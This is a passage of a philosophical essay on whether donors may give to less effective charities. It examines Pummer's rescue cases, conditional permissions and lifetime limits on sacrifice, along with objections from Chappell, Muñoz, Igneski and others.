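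### Is the smaller gift really wrong?

Another response is to deny that saving only one child is wrong. *Something Is Okay!*, a paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, argues that people may do some good for others without doing as much as they can, and presents this as a problem for effective altruism. It compares helping others with improving oneself. Someone who makes considerable sacrifices for her health does not then have to become as healthy as possible.

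The comparison is weak on the most important point, because a person who passes up free extra health loses only her own benefit, whereas the passer-by who saves only one child needlessly lets another die. That may be a reason to think that saving only one child is wrong after all, but it does not yet show that giving to the less effective charity is wrong when the two charities would save different people.

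Pummer (2016) argues that a donor can be free not to give and still be wrong to give to the less effective charity. He imagines two runaway trains, one heading for a single stranger and the other for a hundred. You can stop either train by putting your arm on the track, but you will lose the arm, and you cannot reach both tracks in time. Pummer thinks you may do nothing or save the hundred, but that it would be wrong to save the single stranger. He supports this with the principle that, if all else is equal, it is wrong to do something much worse than an alternative that requires no greater sacrifice from you.

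Pummer put the question to at least 300 people, philosophers and others, and informally estimated that about half found it plausible at first that anyone who may keep her money may also give it to whichever charity she likes. He says the overwhelming majority accept a simpler claim, that it is wrong to save one person rather than five when neither rescue requires a sacrifice, and cites survey data that Mark Kelman and Tamar Kreps published in 2014. He then reasons that if saving the one is wrong in that case, it is also wrong when both rescues require the same sacrifice. This inference seems right, but Taurek would reject the simpler claim it starts from.

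An owner might reply that the money is hers. Pummer answers that ownership is not enough to justify keeping $1,000 when she could save a life by giving it away, without sacrificing anything she cares about. It is then hard to see how ownership could justify spending the money on one stranger rather than a hundred when both gifts cost her the same.

A more serious limit comes from what donors care about. Pummer counts losses to a donor's projects and personal concerns as sacrifices, so giving to a cause she does not care about can be a greater sacrifice than giving the same amount to one she loves. Jeff McMahan gives the example of a philanthropist who is fonder of dogs than of people. He argues that if she need not give at all, the extra sacrifice involved in helping people instead of dogs seems to free her from any duty to help the people. Pummer replies with another version of the train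 case, in which you would lose your arm and get a mild sore throat if you saved the hundred. It still seems wrong to save the one. A slight preference for dogs therefore excuses very little, though a deep attachment might excuse more. Even then, a donor can usually split her gift, and her attachment may not justify giving all of it to the less effective cause.

Pummer's argument is strongest for charities that serve the same cause. He cites a common example in which $40,000 either trains one guide dog in the United States or pays for surgery that restores the sight of 2,000 people in Africa. A donor who simply wants to help blind people has no obvious excuse for choosing the dog. The argument has less force when she compares blindness with animal suffering or existential risk, because she may care much more about one of these than another. Pummer also allows that some causes are too hard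 to compare for there to be a single best charity, so she may choose among several that are better than the rest. His argument is therefore a better defence of charity evaluation than of cause prioritization.

In *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, Sinclair (2018) objects that such arguments are only half-heartedly non-consequentialist, because they let people put themselves first but otherwise rank rescues by how much good each would do. Sinclair thinks this neglects the separateness of persons when people's claims conflict. A thoroughgoing non-consequentialist would start with what individuals can claim from us, and might still arrive at a duty to give effectively. But that duty would cover only gifts that satisfy claims, and it might not always require helping the greater number. If nobody has a claim to a better concert hall, for instance, a patron of music would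 have no duty to find the hall that gives the most pleasure. This claim-based argument would also depend on each of us having extensive duties to rescue strangers, which many people dispute.

Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, offer a principle called Costless Aid that avoids part of this objection. Under this principle, a person has a claim to aid if she is badly off enough and we can benefit her enough, and it is wrong to bear a cost to satisfy one set of claims when the same cost would satisfy a weightier set. This excludes the concert halls, but it doesn't settle when one set of claims is weightier than another, the question Taurek and the contractualists dispute. The principle can be acceptable to everyone only because it leaves that question open, and donors need an answer before they can compare charities.

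### Next best or nothing

Pummer accepts both of Horton's original claims, that the passer-by may do nothing and that it is wrong for her to save only one child. But he denies that it follows from them that she should save neither if she won't save both.

The step relies on a principle that *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*, by Muñoz and Pummer, calls Nothing Else Left. If only two options are permissible and you are not going to take one of them, you ought to take the other. This is obviously correct in many cases. For example, you may say something nice or say nothing, but it is wrong to say something nasty. If you are not going to be nice, you should keep quiet.

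Pummer offers a counterexample to Nothing Else Left. One button would save a hundred children, and another would save the same hundred and also save another child's foot. Pressing either button drops you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you will die in agony. You may refuse to press either one. It also seems wrong to save the hundred and needlessly let the other child lose a foot. Given these two judgments, Nothing Else Left implies that if you are not going to save the foot, you must let all hundred children die.

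Saving the hundred children is far better than doing nothing, whereas a nasty remark is worse than silence. Saving the hundred is wrong only because you could have done something even better for the same sacrifice. Pummer argues that if you won't do the better thing, you have a conditional permission to save the hundred. A conditional permission allows an act given that some better option will not be taken, even if the act is wrong when all options are considered. You may also still refuse to die. Likewise, a donor who won't support the charity that saves two lives may support the one that saves one, or keep her $6,000.

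This is different from advice about how to commit a lesser wrong. Someone who is going to commit murder ought to do it gently, because she has ruled out the only permissible option, which was not to kill. The donor has no such duty to give to the less effective charity, since she is still free not to give.

Muñoz argues in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* that a wrong act can be better than a permissible one because more than one dimension determines whether an act is right. The passer-by has a stronger requiring reason to save one child than to do nothing. But the prospect of losing her arms gives her a permitting reason to do nothing, and she has no comparable reason to save one child instead of two.

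Muñoz and Pummer's revised test for conditional permissions is to set aside the options that the agent will not take, then directly weigh the requiring and permitting reasons for those that remain. Suppose the passer-by could save no children, one, two or three, and that she would lose both arms in any rescue. Each larger group includes the smaller ones. For illustration, suppose the requiring reason to save each child has a strength of 100 and the permitting reason to keep her arms has a strength of 400.

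| What she will not do | Strongest remaining requiring reason | What she may then do | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ruled out | 300, to save three | Save three or none | Saving one or two |
| Save three | 200, to save two | Save two or none | Saving one |
| Save two or three | 100, to save one | Save one or none | Neither remaining option |

Refusing to save all three therefore does not make every lesser rescue acceptable. She still has to save two if she saves anyone, unless she has also ruled out saving two. Pummer's 2019 paper gives the same verdicts in this case with a simpler rule: once some options are excluded, a person may choose the best of the rest or anything that was permissible from the start.

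The two rules differ if her arms matter less, giving her a permitting reason of 250. She must then save all three children, because 250 is less than 300. If she refuses, the simpler rule requires her to save two, since doing nothing was never permissible. The revised test lets her save two or none, because 250 is more than 200. That seems more plausible, because if she would have had no duty to lose her arms for two children, it would be odd for her to acquire one by refusing to save three. She still acts wrongly by doing nothing, since she should have saved all three.

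An option that has been set aside may still affect what you ought to do. In another of Pummer's cases, you can lose both arms to save a child's left arm, or lose both arms to save that arm and also another child's life. Saving only the arm might be admirable if it were all you could do. But when you could also save the life, saving only the arm is arguably so disrespectful to the child who will die that you ought to do nothing instead. Pummer leaves room for this judgement, but it could bring back the original difficulty. If an extremely inefficient gift is similarly disrespectful to the people it fails to help, a donor who insists on making it should perhaps keep her money. Pummer does not think that merely saving one child instead of two is bad enough for this, which leaves open how large the difference between two charities would have to be.

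### Wrong but admirable

Conditional permissions only remove the advice against making the smaller gift; they don't encourage anyone to make it. A critic may also worry that donors who hear that inefficient giving is wrong will stop giving. Pummer doubts this, but has no data. He points out that even if many did stop, a few who moved to far better charities could make up for it. If the better charity saves 100 lives for every one the other saves, a donor who switches to it saves 99 more lives, which offsets the loss of 99 donors who gave the same amount. If it saves only two for every one, a donor who switches offsets the loss of only one.

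McMahan's deeper worry was that the only person who did wrong would also be the only one who did any good. He suggested that saving one child is wrong but not impermissible, a distinction that Pummer finds hard to understand. Pummer instead separates whether an act is permissible from whether the person deserves praise.

Philosophers commonly hold that people deserve blame, not praise, for acting wrongly without an excuse. In *Impermissible yet Praiseworthy*, Pummer argues that an unexcused wrong act can be praiseworthy overall, and more praiseworthy than a permissible alternative. One of his examples is a person who is morally required to become vegan but becomes vegetarian and still consumes dairy. Another is a rescuer who makes a great sacrifice to save some strangers when she could have saved more. She acts wrongly, but may deserve more praise than someone who permissibly saves nobody.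 On this view, a donor who gives $6,000 to save one life when she could have saved two can be criticised for her choice of charity and still deserve more admiration than a neighbour who permissibly keeps his money.

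## Do the rules for rescuing strangers apply to charitable giving?

Cases about trains and collapsing buildings can guide donors only if giving to charity is morally similar to rescuing someone on the spot. Pummer defends this similarity in chapters 5 to 8 of *The Rules of Rescue*. Suppose saving a stranger from drowning in a pond would cost you $6,000, and a malaria charity can save a life for every $3,000 it receives. If $6,000 is all you have and nothing else favours the man in the pond, Pummer thinks it would be wrong to save him, because the same money could save two people from malaria.

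The $3,000 is illustrative but reasonable. GiveWell reported in 2026 that over nineteen years it had directed more than $1 billion to malaria prevention, which it expects to save more than 235,000 lives, at about $4,500 each. Some programmes cost less, and GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) gives $3,000 a life for preventive medicine in Nigeria. At $4,500 a life, your $6,000 would save one and a third people on average, and the case for walking past the pond would be much weaker.

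Igneski rejects Pummer's verdict, even at the price he sets, and expects many readers to do the same. Their disagreement would count against his account, which relies heavily on common intuitions. Pummer can reply that anyone who treats the two rescues differently has to say which difference between them matters.

### From the pond to the charity

Distance is the easiest difference between rescue and charitable giving to dismiss. If you could save a man drowning on another continent by pressing a button, distance would not excuse letting him die. Salience, or how vividly someone's plight strikes you, helps explain why people rush to a pond and ignore a charity's appeal. But a man drowning out of sight is in just as much danger, and you have as much reason to help him if you know he is there.

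Pummer concludes that neither the presence of other potential helpers nor the role of injustice weakens the reason to help. Millions of people could give to the charity, whereas you might be the only person near the pond. But if a dozen bystanders do nothing, the man will still die unless you go in. Injustice also contributes to many deaths from poverty, and those responsible may owe the victims more than you do. But if a bully had pushed the man into the pond, you would have no less reason to pull him out.

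Risk is harder to dismiss, because a donor rarely knows whom she will save. Muñoz's review of *The Rules of Rescue* presents the issue as a choice between two lotteries. One gives Alan a 99% chance of survival. The other picks two people at random from 10 billion and gives them a 99% chance of both surviving. Pummer thinks there is more requiring reason to choose the second, since it will almost certainly save two people, whoever they turn out to be. He makes an exception, which he calls Risky Diffusion, when the chance of saving the larger number is very small. In such cases you may, and perhaps must, save the one person instead.

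Malaria charities seem to fall on the right side of this line. GiveWell estimated that a $7.2 million grant in 2020 would provide 1.6 million bednets in Guinea and save about 1,700 lives, or one life for every 940 nets. Even if only one person slept under each net, the average user's risk of death would fall by only about a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the full point a commenter on the Rethink Priorities post assumed. But the grant as a whole is almost certain to save many people.

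A single donor can be less sure of saving a life. On GiveWell's figures for Nigeria, a monthly treatment costs $1.37 and the average child receives 4.4 of them, so $3,000 pays for roughly 500 children and saves one life on average. If the children's risks are independent, that gift has about a 63% chance of saving anyone, and a gift of $15,000 has a chance of over 99%. Regular donors can therefore be confident of saving lives. But someone who pays for a 1 in 10,000 reduction in the risk of extinction will almost certainly save nobody, which looks like Risky Diffusion. Pummer's argument therefore supports malaria charities much more clearly than efforts to prevent extinction.

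Muñoz thinks even the case for malaria charities has a gap. Ex ante, each of the 10 billion gains only about a 1 in 5 billion chance, which is too little for a partial aggregationist to count against Alan's claim. Pummer is open to partial aggregation, so he has to reject the ex ante view or stop preferring the second lottery. Muñoz suspects Pummer favours the ex post view, but the book never argues for it. A donor who combined the ex ante view with partial aggregation might have to spend money on a few identified patients instead of on a grant like GiveWell's recent $276 million, its largest ever, for about 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

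### When may you stop helping?

If a donation is like a rescue, anyone with money to spare faces one emergency after another. Pummer imagines that every hour you can save a different stranger by giving up that hour of your time. Suppose the requiring reason to save a life has a strength of 100 and the permitting reason to keep an hour for yourself has a strength of 1. If you considered each hour separately, you would have to give up every one.

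Pummer thinks morality does not demand this. He argues that the requiring reason to save the next stranger stays at 100 no matter how many you have saved, but your permitting reason to keep the next hour grows with the sacrifices you make for others over your whole life. Once that permitting reason reaches 100, you may stop. In *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, an interview on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he explains that both past and future sacrifices count. You may make them early, save them for later or spread them out, so long as you reasonably expect to have done enough by the end. The strain of constantly looking out for people to help also counts as a sacrifice.

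This fits the common belief that people have a duty to help but some freedom over when to do so. But since Pummer thinks distance and salience make no difference, a person who has already given a great deal would presumably also be permitted to let a stranger drown in front of her to avoid a fairly small expense. Many people would find that unacceptable, even if they would excuse her from making another donation.

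Pummer thinks that ties people responsibly choose, such as friendships and club memberships, may increase how much they must sacrifice for strangers over a lifetime, while family ties they did nothing to acquire do not. In Muñoz's summary, commitments to a pickleball club cannot justify giving less to charity, but a parent's medical bills can. This distinction prevents people from escaping their duties to strangers by taking on new commitments. But most parents chose to have children, so by the same standard, the cost of raising a child would presumably not reduce what they must give.

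Pummer suggests that a significant proportion of people must spend at least 10% of their lifetime resources on helping others. He told the Blog of the APA that he chose the figure partly because it is simple and familiar from tithing. He also has a hunch that many people in rich countries could give this much with only a small loss of well-being and autonomy. The right figure for each person depends on her income, her cost of living and any expensive needs or disadvantaged relatives she has.

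Igneski wants more than intuition to support Pummer's confidence that permitting and requiring reasons will balance at a moderate level of giving. Pummer compares permitting reasons to a breakwater that holds back a tide of requiring reasons, and Igneski asks how anyone can tell when the permitting reasons are strong enough. Without a deeper account of where both kinds of reason come from, someone who thinks the right figure is 2% or 40% has little reason to change their mind.

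### Twice the money, half the effect

Suppose Pummer's figure is right for a woman who earns $60,000 a year. If she gives 10% of a year's income to the malaria charity, she saves N people. If she gives 20% to a charity that is half as effective, she also saves N, but the same money could have saved 2N. The table uses Pummer's figure of $3,000 per life, so N is two. It also includes an example from his interview, in which a cancer charity saves one life for the amount that saves five from malaria.

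| Gift | Cost per life | Lives saved | Lives the same money could have saved | May she make this gift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to the malaria charity | $3,000 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 20% to a charity half as effective | $6,000 | 2 | 4 | Only with a strong enough personal reason |
| 50% to the cancer charity | $15,000 | 2 | 10 | Only with a strong enough personal reason |
| 10% to the cancer charity | $15,000 | 0.4 on average | 2 | Pummer's argument does not permit it |

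The woman who gives 20% can still be criticised, even though she has saved as many people as she would have by giving 10% effectively and has sacrificed twice as much. Once she is willing to give $12,000, two more people will die if she chooses the weaker charity. Unless she has a reason of her own to prefer it, she is in the same position as the passer-by who gives up both arms and saves only one child.

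A personal connection can change this. For example, if her sister died of cancer, she may have a strong enough permitting reason to support cancer patients. Pummer thinks she could then give half her resources to the cancer charity, at least if this does as much good as the 10% she would otherwise have to give. Her connection to cancer still would not excuse choosing a cancer charity that is much less effective than another.

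She would not count as an effective altruist, because from an impartial point of view her giving does too little good for the money. Pummer therefore concludes that people often have no duty to be effective altruists, even if they have a duty to give a substantial share of what they have. But effectiveness still affects how much she has to give. Because the charity she is attached to does a fifth as much good per dollar, she has to give $30,000 instead of $6,000 to meet her duty.

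People have more moral freedom in how they use their time than in where they give their money. In another of Pummer's examples, you can become a banker who gives generously or a doctor who does humanitarian work. As a banker you would save more lives and be better off yourself, so you cannot justify becoming a doctor as a way to avoid a sacrifice. Pummer still thinks you may become a doctor, because the two careers would lead to completely different lives and you have a permitting reason to decide how your own life goes. Choosing a different charity seldom changes a donor's life in this way.

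In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) agrees that the banker may be doing the better thing. He argues that someone who would donate the extra income can easily have more moral reason to take a well-paid job than to do work that helps people directly. He excludes careers that are themselves wrong, so a contract killer could not justify his job by donating his fees. Pummer can accept this and still hold that the doctor may choose medicine, since a permitting reason can allow someone to take the morally worse of two careers.

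Muñoz, reviewing *The Rules of Rescue*, questions Pummer's appeal to autonomy. Stealing someone's kidney to save your own life would also change how your life unfolds. Pummer says that autonomy never permits violating other people's rights, but Muñoz thinks Pummer cannot explain why. Muñoz would base permissions on rights instead, so that you may keep your kidney because it is yours. This explains the kidney case well but makes a duty to give harder to explain. If ownership permits you to keep things, it should also permit you to keep a spare $1,000 that could save a life, which Pummer denies.

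### Gambling with other people's lives

Donations also differ from simple rescues because they can violate moral constraints, such as the one against killing. Suppose an aid project has a 50% chance of saving 101 people and a 50% chance of killing 100. On average it would save 50.5 people and kill 50, so a donor who only adds up lives should support it. Pummer thinks supporting it would be wrong, because the reason not to kill people is much stronger than the reason to save them. He also rules out lying or stealing to raise money for a good charity.

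Few charities are this dangerous, but any large programme may harm someone; a lorry full of bednets could hit a pedestrian. Pummer requires only that a donation be unlikely to cause significant harm, and ordinary malaria programmes should pass this test. The test is harder to apply to a project that will probably help thousands of people but has, say, a 5% chance of killing a few of them. Muñoz expects readers' main concern about the book to be its brief treatment of risk.

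Igneski raises the possibility of less visible harm. She cites Larry Temkin, who builds on the economist Angus Deaton's criticism of development aid and argues that aid may do more harm than good by weakening the incentive to build accountable local institutions. Pulling a man out of a pond carries no such risk. If Temkin is right about a particular programme, a consequentialist will still support it if the benefits outweigh the harm. Someone who accepts constraints against doing harm may have to refuse even then, depending on whether weakening institutions counts as harming people or as failing to help them. Pummer's rules therefore make a donor's choice depend more on evidence about such effects than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would.

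Igneski also draws on Monique Deveaux, who thinks that discussions of what rich people owe leave out the political action of the poor. This objection does not show that a donor should give less, since the donor could fund organisations that poor people run. But it's difficult to estimate how many lives these organisations save, which makes it hard to use rules designed for rescues to compare them with a bednet charity.

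### What counts as helping the most?

Pummer's definition of effective altruism leaves room for disagreement about how to rank causes. He counts partial aggregationists as effective altruists, although they will sometimes choose different charities from donors who add up everything. He also thinks there may be a set of best charities with no single best one. A donor may then choose any charity in the set, but not one that is clearly worse.

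He may be becoming more sympathetic to fuller aggregation. In his next book, *Hypersensitive Ethics*, he will argue that a slight difference in the facts cannot make an extreme difference in value. He told the Blog of the APA that this supports the view that for any amount of intense pain, some amount of mild pain would be worse. A donor who accepted this view could not dismiss harms just because they are minor.

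Pummer also holds that if you can save only one of two strangers, you may save either, even if one of them would have a better life afterwards. Suppose each would live for another 40 years, one in full health and the other with a chronic illness. Analysts who rank treatments by the healthy years they add may count a year with this illness as 0.7 of a healthy year. Saving the healthy stranger then adds 40 healthy years and saving the other adds 28, so a strict ranking by healthy years puts saving the healthy stranger first.

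Charities rarely face such a simple choice, but the same weights would favour a programme that saves otherwise healthy people over one that saves the same number of people with disabilities. On Pummer's view, a donor may ignore that difference, at least when choosing between two strangers. For whole programmes, this permission may depend on whether individualist permitting reasons accumulate, as in the choice between saving 100 people and 101.

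Counting lives alone would not be enough either. GiveWell mainly funds programmes that reduce child mortality, but it also supports MiracleFeet, which expands access to clubfoot treatment. To compare one child's death with another's disability, a donor needs some measure of how serious each is. She could use healthy years to measure how much clubfoot harms a child without using them to decide which of two dying children to save.

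A larger question is whether someone who does not yet exist can need rescuing. Pummer bases the duty to help on preventing serious harm to people in danger, not on increasing the good in the world. A donor who reduces the risk of extinction may save people alive today, but much of the value longtermists see in this lies in future lives that would otherwise never begin. Chappell thinks additional happy lives make the world better, and that anyone who denies this must say that a utopia would be no better than a barren rock. He allows giving extra weight to people who already exist, but argues that when enough future lives are at stake, even weaker reasons can add up to a very strong one. That argument goes well beyond rescue, and it depends on the kind of adding that Taurek and the contractualists reject.

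### Better, but not required

Chappell's general defence of effective altruism avoids much of the dispute over permissions. He claims only that it is morally better to help others effectively than not to, and leaves open whether anyone has a duty to do so. Even if every available gift goes beyond duty, some can still be better than others. A donor who picks an excellent charity over a still better one has made a kind of mistake, but other people usually have no standing to criticise her for it. Chappell makes an exception for extremely wasteful gifts. Pummer would call many more of these gifts wrong, though he agrees that the donor may deserve praise.

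This lets Chappell avoid Igneski's question about the breakwater, since he does not have to say how large a sacrifice excuses someone from helping. He also offers a compromise to people who put special obligations first. They can meet those obligations, provided these are limited, and then treat effective altruism as an especially good use of what they have left.

Chappell still has to defend the claim that helping more people is better. Goldring, the head of Oxfam GB, objected that his charity should not work only where schooling is cheap. Educating a few children in South Sudan might cost as much as educating many more in Bangladesh, he said, but leaving South Sudan would abandon the children there. Chappell replies that when money is limited, a charity abandons someone whatever it does. If Oxfam educates 100 children in South Sudan when it could have educated 1,000 in Bangladesh, it leaves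 900 more children without help. He thinks it would be unfair to pass over the 1,000 merely because Oxfam has already helped other children in Bangladesh.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that helping some children in every country means abandoning nobody. It does not fully answer Goldring, who worried about excluding the people who most need help. If the South Sudanese children are worse off to begin with, a year of school may matter more for them, or they may have a stronger claim to it. Chappell acknowledges that critics could develop an objection based on fairness, but he doubts that giving everyone a more equal chance of aid would matter. Taurek would object earlier in the argument, because he would not see the 1,000 children's missed schooling as a larger loss than the 100 children's.
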